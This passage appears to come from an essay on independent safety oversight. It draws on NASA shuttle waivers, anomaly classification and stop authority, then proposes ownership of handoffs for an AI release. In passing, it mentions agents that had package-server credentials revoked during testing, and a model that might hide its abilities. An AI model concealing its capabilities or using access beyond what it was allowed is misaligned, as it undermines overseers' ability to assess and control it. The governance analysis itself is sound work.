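The evidence favours giving a few decisions to people outside the program and keeping most of the checking close to it. Outsiders should make a decision when the program benefits from a particular answer and nobody is likely to correct a wrong answer in time.

Waivers fit this description best. The program benefits from each one, and the old waivers on the shuttle's list show that a waiver may go years without another review. Moving the decision could cause long delays, however. An authority that reviewed five waivers a week would need more than 12 years to get through the shuttle's 3,233, so it would have to start with the most dangerous and set expiry dates for the others.

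Deciding what counts as an anomaly matters at least as much, because a problem that nobody has classed as an anomaly may never reach the people who rule on waivers. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how NASA lost independent judgment on this question. In 1981 it set up a panel of safety staff to review newly found hazards in the shuttle. The shuttle program asked to send advisers, who later became members and then took leading roles. By 2000, the program ran the panel and its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. NASA had also limited the panel to "out-of-family" problems, those outside previous experience. The panel still existed, but it did not review the foam hazard that destroyed Columbia, because foam was classed as "in-family".

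Starliner had a similar problem. Isaacman said investigations of its earlier flights had sometimes accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly" or stopped before finding the direct cause, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA did not give the 2024 flight its most serious classification until February 2026, about twenty months after the thrusters failed.

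Stop authority, the recognised right to halt work without the program's consent, should be handled differently from waivers. The person who first sees a danger is often close to the work, and waiting for an independent official could take too long. Anyone involved should therefore be able to stop a risky activity, but someone outside the program should decide whether it may restart. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff took the package server's credentials away from the agents but then resumed testing too soon, which supports separating the two decisions.

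A formal right to stop an operation can also have little effect in practice. NASA told the Columbia Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the Board found that people sometimes disregarded safety "time outs". An organisation can find out whether the right works by counting how often people use it and checking what happened to their careers afterwards.

Testers who help find and fix faults benefit more from working closely with developers than from being independent of them. They need detailed knowledge of the system, problems found early take less work to fix, and a later test can often expose a bad repair. These testers still need some technical independence, such as their own list of threats, and outsiders should repeat a sample of their work. But a separate chain of command for every test would mostly add delay.

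### How severity and reversibility move the line

The case for independence grows with the harm a mistake could do and with the difficulty of undoing it.

| | A mistake can be undone | A mistake cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | The team decides and keeps a record | The team decides after a colleague outside it has checked |
| Severe harm | The team may proceed within fixed limits, and an independent person decides on any restart | An independent authority must approve before work begins |

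STS-121 shows how a decision's place in this table can change. The crew could shelter at the station and await rescue, so the decision to launch was partly reversible for them, though not for the shuttle. That made Griffin's choice to launch easier to defend. Without that shelter, a foam strike could have meant certain death for the crew, and the objectors should have had a veto.

The same approach suggests making mistakes reversible, which may cost less than adding another approval. But people tend to exaggerate how easily they could undo a mistake. Rescuing a shuttle crew from the station would have depended on preparing a second shuttle in time, so someone outside the program should also judge whether a mistake could be undone.

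### Applying this to one AI release

The following scheme for an AI company is a proposal inferred from the evidence above. It does not describe any company's practice, and the Columbia Board did not consider AI.

Suppose the imaginary company from the beginning, whose new model completed 70 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks, appoints a requirements owner. This senior engineer has a small staff and decides what the guardrails must achieve. The board's safety committee sets the owner's budget and pay, and the owner has no revenue or release-date targets. The other owners in the table are named people in the existing teams.

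| Handoff | Owner | What the owner must do | Independence from the release team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment to evaluators | Head of evaluations | Have someone try to reach the internet from inside before each run | Low |
| Evaluators to reviewers | Lead evaluator | Report the tools, attempts and time used, and what might raise the score | Low, with outsiders repeating a sample |
| Reviewers to guardrail builders | Requirements owner | Write down which dangers the guardrails must stop and how reliably | Full |
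| Builders to red team | Lead builder | Supply the version customers will get, after the red team has written its own threat list | Low |
| Red team to authors of the risk report | Lead red teamer | Approve the final wording of the findings and their caveats | Moderate |
| Risk report to the executive | Requirements owner | Rule on every unmet requirement before the executive decides | Full |
| Alerts during testing and use to the response team | Incident owner | Classify each serious alert and decide when work may restart | Full |

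Suppose the guardrails must block 99% of a set of dangerous requests, and two days before release they block 97%. The builders ask for a waiver and have to explain why 97% is safe enough. The requirements owner could refuse, or could let 20 vetted laboratories use the model for 30 days while the builders improve the classifier. The executive may delay the release for other reasons but may not overrule a refusal. An appeal goes to the board's safety committee, which must record the reasons for its decision.

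The company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, so a small release of this kind is mostly reversible. It is less reversible if someone obtains instructions for making a pathogen in the first hour. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, is irreversible, so the owner should have to approve it in advance, and a promise to watch for misuse would not be enough.

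The earlier formula roughly shows how cautious the owner should be. If a week's delay costs $20 million and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it removes a risk of more than 1 in 10,000. If more testing has a one-in-ten chance of finding and removing the danger, the danger must have a probability above 1 in 1,000 to justify the delay. Nobody can measure such small probabilities for a new model, so the owner must rely on judgement and will sometimes block a safe release. The company can limit the damage by giving the owner a deadline for each ruling and later reviewing how many refusals were unnecessary.

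A written requirement that a test network be closed is easy to apply. A requirement for a model that might hide its abilities is much harder to write, and the owner's first version will probably be wrong. The owner therefore needs to talk to the builders and evaluators constantly, as Naval Reactors' engineers talk to the people running the reactors, and to revise the requirements as everyone learns more. The owner should not make these changes in the last days before a release, when it can be hard to tell a new requirement from a disguised waiver.

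Even a well-designed requirements owner is only partly independent, because the board's members also want the company to succeed. Partial independence may be acceptable for a release the company can reverse. If a release could do severe and permanent harm to people outside the company, a public authority should give final approval, and it would need engineers who know the models well.
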